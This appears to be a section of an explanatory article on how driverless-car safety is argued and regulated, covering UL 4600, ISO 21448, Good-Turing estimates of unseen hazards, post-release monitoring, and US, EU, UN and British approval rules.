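UL 4600 is an American standard for the safety cases of autonomous products, including driverless cars. Koopman led the work on it, and UL first published it in 2020. It lists topics, hazards and common mistakes that a developer must address or, for many of them, explain why they don't apply. The list includes software changes, the behaviour of other road users, and people who support the car remotely. The standard sets no minimum mileage or pass mark for a driving test, but it does call for an assessment by someone independent of the development team.

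This flexibility suits a technology that is still changing, but two companies could both follow UL 4600 and accept very different levels of risk. The standard requires them to state and defend their criteria, though a regulator or the public still has to decide whether those criteria are strict enough.

ISO 21448, published in 2022, deals with the "safety of the intended functionality". It covers cases in which everything works as designed and the car still does something dangerous, perhaps because its designers never thought of the situation. A car that misinterprets a driver's wave usually has this kind of problem. Older car-safety standards concentrate on faults, such as a broken sensor or a software crash.

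The standard sorts scenarios by whether they are hazardous and whether the developers know about them:

| | Known | Unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Not hazardous | Ordinary cases the car handles safely | Cases nobody has considered, but which the car would handle safely |
| Hazardous | Cases the developers must fix or avoid | Cases the developers have yet to discover |

Developers reduce the known hazardous scenarios by improving the car or narrowing its operational design domain. They reduce the unknown ones by searching for them on the road and in simulation, then treating each one they find as known. The standard calls for evidence that the remaining risk in both groups is acceptably low. This evidence is hard to produce for unknown scenarios because nobody can list them for testing.

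It is possible to estimate how often they will occur, though. A method that I. J. Good developed from work by Alan Turing uses the number of kinds of event that have appeared exactly once. Suppose a fleet drives 10 million miles and meets 40 hazardous surprises. Some kinds appear several times, but ten appear only once. The estimated rate at which the fleet will meet kinds it has never seen is then

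10 / 10,000,000 miles = one per million miles

If further driving produces mostly surprises of kinds already seen, the estimate falls. The calculation requires someone to notice each surprise and decide whether it is a new kind, and it assumes that future driving will resemble past driving. A company that moves into a new city should expect the rate to rise again.

Both standards therefore require monitoring after release. Under UL 4600, developers choose measurements that would show whether a claim in the safety case is false. For yielding, they might measure how often another driver has to brake hard for the car, how often the car stays stopped when it should have gone, and how long it waits for remote assistance. A limit on that wait could have triggered a warning during the power cut before the streets filled up, and it would have been more useful if someone had already decided what the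 fleet should do when the limit was exceeded.

Machine learning makes safety cases harder to write. *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025), a US National Academies report, describes a gap between machine-learning research, which mostly rewards good average performance on test data, and safety engineering, which has to limit rare but serious failures. It calls for research into detecting inputs unlike the training data and building systems that stay safe when a learned part is wrong. The report covers safety-critical machine learning in general, and much of it sets out research priorities, so it doesn't give developers a finished method for proving that a car that relies on machine learning yields safely.

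### What regulators require

American federal law has no general approval test for driving software. Manufacturers certify that their own vehicles meet federal safety standards, most of which concern equipment such as brakes and airbags. NHTSA can investigate after problems appear and order a recall. It receives crash reports under its Standing General Order, but, as IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) explains, companies don't have to report their mileage. This makes it impossible to calculate a crash rate for a company that keeps its mileage private.

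Since June 2025, the order has had higher damage thresholds, closer to those for human drivers, which removes many trivial scrapes from the data. Teoh and colleagues want NHTSA to go further and require mileage by month and location, with driverless and supervised operation reported separately. That would greatly improve comparisons of crash rates, but regulators would also need counts of encounters to measure yielding in rare situations.

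States can add their own rules. California requires permits for testing and for commercial service. A 2024 state law also allows police, from July 2026, to send a company a notice when its driverless car breaks a traffic law. These notices can record a failure to yield that causes no crash, but only when an officer sees it.

The European Union requires approval before a fully automated vehicle goes on sale. Under Implementing Regulation 2022/1426, the manufacturer must give the approval authority a description of the system and its safety analysis. The authority audits the company's safety management and tests the vehicle on a track and on public roads. If the manufacturer relies on simulation, it must show that its simulator is credible. The manufacturer must also report on safety once the vehicles are in service.

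The regulation includes an indicative target of one death per 10 million hours of operation. By the rule of three, showing that a system meets this target through driving alone would take 30 million hours without a death, or 750 million miles at an average of 25 miles per hour. In practice, a manufacturer has to rely on the other evidence in its file.

Many countries, including those of the European Union, use UN rules when approving vehicles. UN Regulation 157, in force since 2021, covers automated lane-keeping on roads that pedestrians and cyclists may not use and where a barrier separates opposing traffic. It requires an audit and physical tests, but the roads it covers have no four-way stops or crosswalks. Negotiators have since drafted a wider regulation for automated driving systems, with a vote planned for June 2026. The draft combines a safety case, an audit of the company, tests,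 and monitoring in service.

Britain passed its Automated Vehicles Act in 2024 and plans to implement it fully in the second half of 2027. The Act requires the government to set safety principles under which authorised vehicles will be at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers. Comparing a fleet with the average driver, as Waymo and the IIHS do, can't on its own establish that the fleet meets this standard.
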